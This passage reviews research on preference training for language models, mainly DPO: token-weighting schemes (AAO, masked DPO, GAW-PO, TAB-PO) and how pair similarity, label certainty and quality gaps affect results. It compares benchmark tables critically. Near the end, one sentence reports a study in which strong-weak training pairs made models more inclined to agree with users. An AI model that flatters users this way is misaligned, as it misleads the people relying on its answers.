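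Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that weighting tokens breaks DPO's exact link to the penalized reward problem, because a weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of two response probabilities. In the gradient, each weight scales its token's contribution.

### Llama 3's formatting tokens

Meta used a simple form of token weighting in 2024. Llama 3's conversation format has header tokens, which show who is sending a message and to whom, and termination tokens, which show when a turn ends. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta left both kinds out of the DPO loss. When the loss included them, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesized that DPO was training the model to make the same tokens more and less probable at once.

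A header that opens both responses follows the same text in each, so its gradients cancel exactly and masking it makes no direct difference. A termination token follows different text in each response, so some of its gradient remains. This would account for both symptoms, since the model may run on and repeat itself if the remaining gradient makes stopping less probable, or break off early if it makes stopping more probable.

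Meta doesn't report results with and without the mask. It also added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with a coefficient of 0.2, partly to preserve formatting, so it isn't clear how much the mask contributed.

### Downweighting words that have a match

Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), by Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary words. It compares tokens by their input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before processing the text. For each token, AAO finds the highest cosine similarity with any token in the other response, then rescales the results to a score S between 0 and 1. (The printed formula would give every token a score of 1, but the accompanying text describes rescaling over all the similarities between the two responses.) Two thresholds, a and b, divide the tokens into three groups.

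| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Above a | (1 − S)² |
| Between b and a | 1 |
| Below b | 1 + S |

A small additional network sets the thresholds a and b during training. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, a token with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, one with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a score of 0.2 has a weight of 1.2. The low-scoring tokens are meant to be the words that decide the preference, so it is odd that the formula gives a token with a score of 0, the most distinctive possible, a weight of only 1.

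Li and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate followed by the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Model | DPO | Random weights | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 22.5% / 26.0% | 19.1% / 25.4% | 28.4% / 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 45.9% / 29.6% | 36.4% / 27.9% | 48.1% / 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 20.5% / 8.1% | 17.7% / 8.6% | 25.0% / 13.6% |
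| Mistral 7B, instruct | 32.6% / 17.0% | 30.1% / 16.8% | 36.7% / 24.2% |

AAO beat DPO in every case, by 2.2 to 5.9 points on AlpacaEval and by 5.5 to 15.0 on Arena-Hard. Random weights did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval for all four models, so uneven weights alone don't help. AAO added only 0.4% to training time in one test. But Li and colleagues give no standard errors, and the abstract's figure of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval is for the raw win rate, which doesn't adjust for length.

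The gains also depend heavily on the weighting curve. With five other curves, the base Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 18.6% to 28.0%, and the lowest of these was below DPO's.

Another complication is that the extra loss used to train the threshold network includes a term that rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response. As written, that term doesn't contain the thresholds, so it would train the language model directly, much like the supervised loss that Meta added to DPO. Some of AAO's advantage may therefore come from this term rather than from the token weights. Running DPO with the same term and equal token weights would show how much.

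### Masking the most common tokens

Saini and colleagues count how often each distinct token appears in the first 4,000 training pairs, in chosen and rejected responses together, and give a weight of 0 to any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. This removes about 50 tokens from the score, including "the", "and" and "to", punctuation, Markdown symbols and line breaks. The method doesn't compare the two responses in a pair, and the list stays fixed during training and would be the same if every label were reversed.

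The motivation is that a few tokens account for most of what two responses share. In HH-RLHF, 69 distinct tokens make up 85.9% of this overlap and 55.1% of all response tokens. The concentration is weaker in a version of UltraFeedback with responses from Llama 3, where the 50 or so most common tokens make up 47–52% of the overlap and 36–41% of the text, depending on the tokenizer.

Any set of tokens that makes up much of the text will also make up much of the overlap. To control for this, Saini and colleagues compared the common tokens, which cover 37.6% of the text with the Qwen tokenizer, with random sets of tokens that cover the same share. The common tokens accounted for 49.0% of the overlap and the random sets for 37.5% on average, so common tokens are shared about 1.3 times as much as expected from their frequency alone.

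They may or may not also carry less information about the preference. To test this, Saini and colleagues edited responses from HH-RLHF and had PairRM, an existing reward model that compares two responses, choose between them.

| What PairRM compared | Agreement with human labels | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Only the common tokens | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Everything except the common tokens | 61.4% | 0.97 |
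| Responses with as many random tokens deleted | 56.7% | 0.60 |

PairRM did barely better than guessing when given only the common tokens. Deleting them lowered agreement by 6.4 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random tokens lowered it by 11.1. Common tokens evidently matter less individually than the rest, but they still matter, because deleting them removed more than a third of PairRM's advantage over guessing.

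Saini and colleagues caution that the edits also change length and coherence. A string of commas and "the" is unlike a reward model's normal input, so the 51.7% result doesn't show that these words are uninformative within a sentence. The test is also harsher than the training method, which leaves every word in the text.

Masking improved both models that Saini and colleagues trained. The ranges are the paper's uncertainty estimates.

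| Model and benchmark | DPO | Masked DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 50.4% ± 0.7 | 53.1% ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 34.9% ± 0.7 | 36.5% ± 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 49.7% ± 0.7 | 52.8% ± 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 52.1% ± 0.7 | 53.4% ± 0.6 |

The paper doesn't define these estimates. If they are independent standard errors, the AlpacaEval gains are 2.7 and 3.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly convincing, and the Arena-Hard gains are 1.9 and 1.5 times, which is less convincing.

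The results at different thresholds are harder to reconcile with the theory. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 50.4% with no mask, 48.2% with about 25 tokens masked, 53.1% with 50 and 42.7% with 100. If common tokens simply diluted the signal, masking the 25 most common ones should have raised the win rate somewhat, but it lowered it. The best result may be partly due to chance, especially since the thresholds were compared on a benchmark that also provides the main result.

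A control that masked 50 randomly chosen tokens scored 50.2%, about the same as DPO. This control is weaker than it looks, because 50 random tokens cover almost none of the text, so masking them is nearly the same as ordinary DPO. In the experiment with the Qwen tokenizer, a random set needed about 20,900 distinct tokens to cover as much text as the 52 most common ones.

Saini and colleagues also found that masking made the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses less similar at every checkpoint they measured. This could reduce gradient entanglement, in which an update meant for one response also affects the other, but they don't claim that it solves the problem.

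### Sparing the useful parts of a rejected response

A rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, leaves the chosen response unchanged and weakens the penalty on rejected tokens that seem useful. It computes the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability, then takes the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score, s, and a higher score means a weaker penalty.

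If m is the largest absolute score in the rejected response, the token's weight is

w = σ(−s / m).

Since s/m lies between −1 and 1, every rejected token's weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73, while every chosen token keeps a weight of 1. The rejected token that conflicts most with the chosen response therefore gets at most 73% of its usual penalty. GAW-PO thus distinguishes between rejected tokens and also roughly halves the weight of the rejected response as a whole, much as *DPO-Shift* reduces it by a small constant factor.

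A token's weight depends on its context. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a list in the JSON data format and no other text, and the rejected response opens with a code fence, the marker that sets off a block of code. The fence gets a high weight there, but a low weight in another example without that instruction. In a rejected chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

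Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. The average score was 39.86 before preference training, 41.02 with DPO and 41.99 with GAW-PO. They report standard deviations over three runs for each benchmark but not for the average. If the scores vary independently, GAW-PO's gain of 0.97 points over DPO has a standard error of about 0.18, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

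The gain is uneven, however. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but trailed it by 3.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

GAW-PO also trained at five times the learning rate of the DPO model in this comparison (0.00001 versus 0.000002). In a separate experiment that used the higher rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at large values of β, which seem to include the 0.1 used in the main comparison. Some of the 0.97 points may therefore come from the learning rate.

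GAW-PO's advantage is much clearer when β is small, which lets the model move further from its reference. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than DPO at any β in the experiment. Two controls help separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of a weaker penalty.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average score at β = 0.002 |
|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 |
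| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 |

Halving the penalty on every rejected token prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the tokens by their gradients added another 2.1 points, but more than half of that gain came from a single programming benchmark, HumanEval+. GAW-PO scored 75.4 on it, compared with 62.4 for the uniform weights. On the other ten benchmarks, GAW-PO's average advantage was 1.0 point.

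Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run, even though Dutulescu and colleagues measured gradients in a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A developer can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data. But the weights are based on the model's gradients before training, and those gradients change as the model learns.

### Restoring shared tokens the model is unsure of

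Lowering the weight of a shared token protects it from a harmful update, but doesn't help if the model was already bad at producing it. In the opening that two responses share, DPO gives no direct correction because the gradients cancel. Fodeh and colleagues address this with TAB-PO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a second term:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of −log p over chosen tokens with p < τ.

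Here p is the probability the model currently gives a token in the chosen response, τ is a confidence threshold and λ sets the strength of the term. In the paper's standard configuration, τ is 0.87 and λ is 0.5. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.9 is left out. The term applies to any token in the chosen response below the threshold, whether or not the rejected response also contains it.

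TAB-PO is designed for pairs of nearly identical structured outputs, where the rejected output is a copy of the correct one with a plausible error. About 60% of the pairs imitate mistakes the fine-tuned model made on held-out data, and experts wrote the other 40% to cover known ambiguities.

Fodeh and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on patient messages and scientific abstracts. The table shows some of the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missing and false items.

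| Task | Before preference training | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages, broad labels | 79.1 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Patient messages, detailed labels | 74.5 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| Abstracts, relations between terms | 50.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Abstracts, mentions of the same thing | 40.2 | 40.6 | 46.2 |

Across all six models, TAB-PO improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 3.8 points on patient messages and 5.8 on abstracts. It beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. Each score is an average of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

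These gains may come less from selecting tokens than from adding a supervised loss. With Llama 3.2 3B, raising τ from 0.87 to 0.95 changed the scores by less than half a point. This is unsurprising because tokens the model predicts confidently have small gradients. A supervised loss on every token in the chosen response might therefore work nearly as well, but the paper's ablations don't test this.

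Lowering τ to 0.25 had a much larger effect, reducing the score for broad labels from 80.5 to 61.6. This is puzzling, because a lower threshold leaves fewer tokens in the extra term and so brings the loss closer to DPO, which scored 74.8 with the same model. Perhaps the DPO model used a different β.

### One pair under four rules

Suppose a prompt asks which of two cities is larger. The chosen response is "Paris is larger than Lyon" and the rejected one is "Lyon is larger than Paris". If each word is one token wherever it appears, the four methods assign these weights to "is" and "Paris".

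| Method | "is", chosen | "is", rejected | "Paris", chosen | "Paris", rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AAO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking common tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GAW-PO | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| TAB-PO | 1, plus extra if p < 0.87 | 1 | 1, plus extra if p < 0.87 | 1 |

When two responses use the same words but swap the cities, AAO gives every token a weight of 0 because each word has an exact match in the other response. The preference loss then provides no gradient, although the label is clear and the responses contradict each other. AAO misses the swap because it compares input embeddings, which represent words without their context. Dutulescu and colleagues make the same criticism with a rejected maths solution, in which a wrong "2" counts as shared because the chosen solution has a "2" elsewhere.

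Masking common tokens works well here because it drops "is" and keeps the city names. GAW-PO keeps every token but weakens the penalty on the rejected sentence. TAB-PO adds a push towards any chosen word to which the model assigns a low probability.

The methods also differ in how they treat shared openings. If both sentences begin with "The capital of Australia is", DPO's gradients for those words cancel, and AAO gets the same result by removing the words from the score. GAW-PO gives each shared word a weight of 1 in the chosen sentence and at most 0.73 in the rejected one, so the gradients only partly cancel and training makes the opening more probable. TAB-PO makes a shared word more probable only if the model is unsure of it. These updates are useful if the shared words are right, but no rater compared those words with an alternative.

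AAO might also suppress the words that matter in the Canberra pair. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both name Australian cities, so their input embeddings are probably similar. If their similarity score exceeds the upper threshold, AAO will downweight the only words that differ between the sentences.

### When a common word decides the preference

"This mushroom is safe to eat" and "This mushroom is not safe to eat" differ by one very common word. Any rule that masks tokens by frequency risks masking such a word. Saini and colleagues list the tokens their rule masks for three tokenizers, and "not" isn't among them, so the difference between the two sentences would remain. Only the threshold keeps "not" off the list, and a lower one might have masked it.

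Numbers are a more immediate problem. The list for Qwen 2.5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, includes every digit from 0 to 5. If a correct solution ends in 12 and an otherwise identical wrong one ends in 13, the mask removes the difference between them. The lists come from an analysis of UltraFeedback, and the mask shown in the paper for its training method contains no digits. But a developer who applied the same rule to a mathematics dataset would probably mask digits, because they are more common there.

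In the brainstorming pair, the mask would cover "to" but not "into", so training would still raise the probability of "into" without directly penalizing "to".

### Disagreement about which tokens deserve weight

Many other methods weight tokens, but they differ in which tokens they emphasize. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) emphasizes the words that differ between the responses and, in the chosen response, emphasizes them more where the model is less confident. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) instead gives more weight to tokens that have a counterpart with a similar meaning and role in the other response. AAO would reduce the weight of many of these tokens.

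Reweighting similar tokens in either direction can make sense. The two occurrences of "the" in a pair are similar and usually irrelevant, while "Canberra" and "Sydney" are similar because they are rival answers to the same question. A similarity score for individual tokens has trouble separating these cases, just as a score for whole responses does.

One way round this is to use a model's judgement of the pair. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the language model to compare the two responses, then derive the weights from its attention, the internal values that determine how much each token draws on the others. This method accounts for context and needs only two extra passes through the model per example, but the quality of the weights depends on the model's judgement. *PORT* (2026) also weights tokens without an external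 reward model, aiming to make training less sensitive to wrong labels.

Comparisons between these methods are still incomplete. *TD-DPO* (2026), which applies token-level training to conversations about autism, lists four weighting methods from 2025 alone and two more that select tokens. Saini and colleagues tested their mask against several token-level methods, but not AAO, GAW-PO or TAB-PO.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO, which averaged 40.52, half a point below DPO. That is a poor result for a method that beat DPO in every comparison in its own paper. But they fixed AAO's thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 instead of learning them, and they used benchmarks with checkable answers, whereas Li and colleagues mostly had a language model judge open-ended answers. They also trained the AAO model at the same low learning rate as the DPO model.

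## Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that language models learn more from dissimilar pairs, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best result from pairs they had deliberately made similar. But similarity wasn't all that varied in either study. The pairs also differed in how reliable their labels were, how good the chosen responses were and how much better they were than the rejected ones, and each of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

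### How certain the labels are

In REAL, the responses were produced first and then labeled by votes or raters. When two such responses are alike, they are often about equally good. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave both responses the same rating in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs. Each of these pairs still has a chosen and a rejected response, like the brainstorming pair, so DPO treats the tie as a preference.

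Nath and colleagues keep tied pairs but change what the model learns from them. If both responses are rated 7 or higher, their method drops the comparison and trains the model to imitate the chosen response. In the brainstorming pair, this would raise the probability of "INFUSE", which DPO doesn't do directly. If both are rated below 4, the method only lowers the probability of the rejected response. For a summarization dataset without ratings, they sort the pairs partly by edit distance. Edit distance may be a fair guide to how strongly one sampled summary is preferred to another, but it would put the Canberra and Sydney pair among the weakest preferences.

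When a pair is made by revising an answer to improve it, or by inserting errors into it, the developer knows which response should be better before anyone compares the two. Djuhera and colleagues had a reward model score both responses in five datasets. The model's preferences matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. They matched more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected programs contain deliberate bugs, even though some of the paired programs are almost identical.

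The table sorts the main kinds of pair by similarity and label certainty.

| | Label fairly certain | Label often doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Responses alike | CLAIR's revisions, SPaR's corrections, Code-Preference-Pairs | REAL's hard pairs, near-duplicates with equal ratings |
| Responses unlike | REAL's easy pairs, a strong model's answers over a weak model's | Not tested separately |

REAL compares similar pairs with doubtful labels to dissimilar pairs with more certain labels, so it can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of label certainty. CLAIR's revised pairs and ordinary on-policy pairs are almost equally similar (43% and 39% by Jaccard similarity), so that comparison varies label certainty much more than similarity. In both studies, training on the pairs with more certain labels worked better, so their results are compatible.

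The best test of similarity itself is another comparison from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. In two of their datasets, GPT-4 Turbo always wrote the chosen response and Llama the rejected one, so the labels should be about equally reliable. Training worked much better when GPT-4 Turbo had revised Llama's response than when it had written its own from scratch, which made the pairs less similar. This suggests that similar pairs are better when the labels are reliable, although the chosen responses may also have differed in quality between the datasets.

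No study has trained a model only on dissimilar pairs with doubtful labels, such as the two answers to "How have you been?" that both got a 7. MultiPref has four human judgements per pair, so a developer could group its pairs by similarity and by agreement between raters, then train a separate model on the same number of pairs from each group. If the model trained on dissimilar pairs with doubtful labels did as badly as those trained on similar pairs, the labels would be a more likely cause of REAL's result than similarity.

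Researchers may also be able to find clear preferences without raters. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) divides each response's log-probability under the reference model by the response's length and keeps the pairs in which the two results differ most. In UltraFeedback, these pairs also had larger differences in GPT-4's ratings, whichever response the reference model favoured. Llama 3 8B scored 7.80 on MT-Bench when trained on the top 31% of pairs, compared with 7.40 when trained on the full dataset. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the pairs and gained only 0.17. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful control.

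Diwan and colleagues seem to contradict DCRM because the two use the log-probability gap differently. DCRM estimates the quality gap with a reward model, so it can penalize a large log-probability gap. Diwan and colleagues use the log-probability gap as a substitute for the quality gap. The two measures also handle length differently.

### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan, Cai and colleagues, argues that DPO depends mainly on how good the chosen responses are. It starts from a formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

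π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x).

Here π_w is the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Changing the rejected responses has little effect if the change affects only texts that are almost never chosen. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, so the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become.

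That limit doesn't follow for the values of β that developers normally use. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, from best to worst, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the reference model and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among the chosen responses. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the trained model gives the best response a probability of 0.6. If β is 0.1, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power and the probability exceeds 0.999. The model's responses are then much better on average than the chosen ones. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the model can still surpass its chosen data.

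The proof also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent. CLAIR produces the chosen response by revising the rejected one, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied the quality of the chosen or rejected response, one at a time. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

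| Quality of the response that varied | Chosen varied, rejected always worst | Rejected varied, chosen always best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by only 2.9. With UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks (AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval) rose slightly at every step as the rejected responses got worse, though Pan and colleagues see no steady trend.

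Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap if the rejected response stays the same. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only the rejected ones. Increasing the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and increasing it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. This supports their view that selecting high-contrast pairs helps mainly because the chosen responses in those pairs are better.

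The source of a rejected response can still matter more than its quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, using the trained model's own answers as rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than they got from any change in the quality of the rejected responses.

They also derive that if the rejected responses always come from the current model, DPO approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The win rates were indeed close, at 37.6% for this version of DPO and 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

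The quality of the chosen responses may also have contributed to REAL's result, because picking a different pair can change which response is chosen. But it can't fully explain CLAIR's result, because GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers helped Llama only when Llama was trained to imitate them.

### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues, makes almost the opposite claim, that a model can learn from the gap between two responses even if both are worse than its own.

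Geng and colleagues isolated the effect of the difference between chosen and rejected responses in a small formatting experiment. Before the training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer. When they trained it to imitate answers with three sections, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three sections to two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three sections left it almost unchanged. The model had learned to write more or fewer sections rather than a particular number, and it went far beyond anything in the data.

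The same thing happens with useful qualities. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 model on pairs of answers, always labelling the one from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave an average of 63.0.

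They explain this with a proof for a simple classifier. Suppose the ideal parameters point in the direction (1, 0), the better teacher's in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and the worse teacher's in the direction (0.2, 0.98). Neither teacher is close to the ideal, but the difference between them, (0.3, −0.11), points mostly in the ideal direction. The student improves as long as this benefit outweighs any overlap between the teachers' errors and its own. With many parameters, these errors are usually almost unrelated, so they overlap little.

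Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only until they were about as good as the trained model's own.

Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour, since both responses were much better than Tülu's own. The labels may also have been less reliable, because models this strong probably write answers of similar quality.

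Pan and colleagues credit the chosen response and Geng and colleagues credit the gap partly because they used different benchmarks. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points but improved MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by only 0.9 to 3.4. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. The starting model doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies trained the same Tülu 3 model. The two claims also overlap, since in both accounts some contrast is necessary and more of it soon stops helping.

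*Olmo 3* combined pairs from a strong and a weak model with pairs that a GPT model had judged, and found that the two kinds of data improved different skills.

### When every pair comes from the same two models

A reliable quality gap can still come with a misleading difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this happens when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones. A classifier that looks only at this feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

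½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If a larger model writes every chosen response and uses bold text in 80% of its answers, while a smaller model writes every rejected response and uses it in 30%, a classifier that picks the response with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right about 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. In a dataset built from many models, the model that uses more bold text writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so bold text predicts the chosen response less accurately.

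Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models. They also trained it on the same prompts with answers from fixed pairs of models. The original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Yet models trained on fixed pairs ranked the answers in the training pairs correctly much more often, which suggests that they had learned to recognize which model wrote each answer. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly distinguished the answers of one pair of models.

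They then drew the answers from nine models, using benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model's answer was chosen. Three of the four trained models improved more than they had with single pairs, but all four stayed well below their results with judged data. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that responses from a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as the original data for OLMo 2 7B. One possible reason is length. Geng and colleagues' rejected responses were longer on average, while Curci and colleagues discarded truncated answers, and the chosen response was longer in about 82% of their Qwen pairs. But their OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length and also did badly, so length can't be the whole reason.

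Fixed pairs can also pass on unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on strong-weak pairs can become more likely to agree with users, even when the training prompts are unrelated to agreement.

Being certain which response is better isn't enough to make a dissimilar pair useful. If the two sources differ consistently in style, training rewards the style as reliably as the quality. This may be why Llama got worse when it was trained to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, and why training it to prefer revised versions of its own answers worked better.

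### How much worse the rejected response should be

The common practice of pairing the best and worst samples becomes less effective as a developer samples more responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) treats the rewards of a model's responses to a prompt as roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and compares all 21 pairings of seven positions in this distribution on four models. Pairs with small reward gaps did poorly, but a rejected response at about μ − 2σ worked better than the lowest-scoring one.

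The decline occurs because the worst response becomes more extreme as more responses are sampled. In a normal distribution, the worst of five samples lies about 1.2σ below the mean on average, and the worst of 100 about 2.5σ below. An extreme response may be broken or off-topic, and the model learns little from seeing that it is worse than a good answer.

The paper's practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. As more samples are drawn, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about as bad. The worst of five is usually closer to the mean than μ − 2σ, so the rejected response's exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extremes. Pan and colleagues used only five responses per prompt, so they could easily have missed the harm from extreme rejected responses.

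*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* also found that very small gaps are worse. It compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of 1, 2 and at least 3. The smallest gap gave the worst result on all six measures. The largest gap was best on four, and a gap of 2 was slightly better on the other two. The paper attributes this to label noise, because a judge's error is less likely to reverse a large gap.

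For reasoning problems, the final answer may be a poor measure of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination improved an 8-billion-parameter model's maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The differences are small, but evidently either the preference label carried information about more than the final answer, or DPO helped for reasons unrelated to the label.

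Lee and colleagues also had a judge rate the reasoning itself. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in quality, particularly in how well each step followed from the last, matched or beat training on all 16,500. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions improved results in science and programming but hardly changed them in maths. The rejected solutions always came from the same small model, so the quality of the chosen solutions and their gap from the rejected ones increased together, and the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

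### Easy pairs or difficult ones

Studies that rank pairs by how difficult they are for a model also disagree. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the training data in half, train a model on one half with DPO and measure its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this with different splits, then discard the pairs with the highest average loss. Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

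They argue that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's ability rather than mislabelled. Their evidence is that performance didn't recover when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. But this only rules out that most of those labels were wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong, and if they were random, reversing them would change nothing. A better test was to reverse only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's rankings, which raised the two win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. Even this leaves near-ties in the data, where neither label is useful.

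The evidence about model size is more persuasive. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model did best when it kept 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter one did best with 81%. Label errors would be the same for both models, so the difficulty of a pair must depend partly on the model. This fits the reward-model experiments in which only the smallest model benefited from dissimilar pairs.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends nearly the reverse, keeping pairs with a small difference between their implicit rewards because these have larger gradients. The paper explicitly assumes that the labels are right, but a mislabeled pair with a small difference has an equally large gradient. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) similarly argues that better rejected responses keep pairs informative by narrowing the gap. However, every pair starts DPO with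 an implicit reward difference of zero, regardless of its quality gap, so a narrower gap can have this advantage only later in training.

Difficulty and similarity are also different properties. The Canberra and Sydney pair is easy for a model that knows Australia's capital, even though its two sentences are nearly identical. A filter that removes difficult pairs could therefore keep many of the similar pairs that REAL would discard.

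### Length, the training objective and the measure of similarity

Response length can affect both which pairs are selected and how models score in tests. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, a fifth of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones by more than about 540 tokens, so selecting for a large gap or low similarity could also select for length. CHES scores also depend on length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 16.4 points and its length-adjusted win rate by 12.0, so some of the raw gain probably came from longer answers.

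The training objective explains much of the apparent conflict between REAL and CLAIR. REAL mainly used DPO. Under DPO, CLAIR's revised pairs had no advantage over ordinary on-policy pairs on the main benchmark, but they did better under APO-zero, which is designed to keep the chosen response's reward from falling. REAL's pairs haven't been tested with APO-zero. If it helped the hard pairs more than the easy ones, the loss would partly explain why similar pairs did badly.

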